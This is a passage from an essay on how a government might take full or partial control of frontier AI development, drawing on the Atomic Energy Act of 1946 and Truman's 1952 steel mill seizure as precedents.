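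A government might also decide that frontier AI was too dangerous for private companies but too valuable to stop. The United States treated nuclear technology this way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of nearly all nuclear material and the plants that made it, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. During that period, the American stockpile grew from about nine nuclear weapons in 1946 to more than 1,000 in 1953. A government can therefore ban private work on a technology while developing it very quickly itself.

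Taking over AI companies would be harder, because private investors already own the chips, data centers and models. A president probably could not do it alone. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so without Congress.

Partial control is more likely. The government could pay companies to train models in guarded facilities, require security clearances and decide who may use the results. The NSA's reported request to confine cryptography research to small teams was a step in this direction. Public ownership could also take a milder form. In June, Sanders proposed a public investment fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Cappelletti. If the fund held their shares, the government would profit from their growth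 and have another reason not to stop it.

Government control would be most likely after the pathogen attack or the grid failure, because both would make the models look like weapons. No recent case tests that prediction. It would probably last longer than a moratorium, since the agencies running the work would want to keep control. Government control could reduce the commercial pressure to rush, but it would also make accidents easier to hide. To the public, it might look like a ban, with no new models for sale, while training continued in secret.
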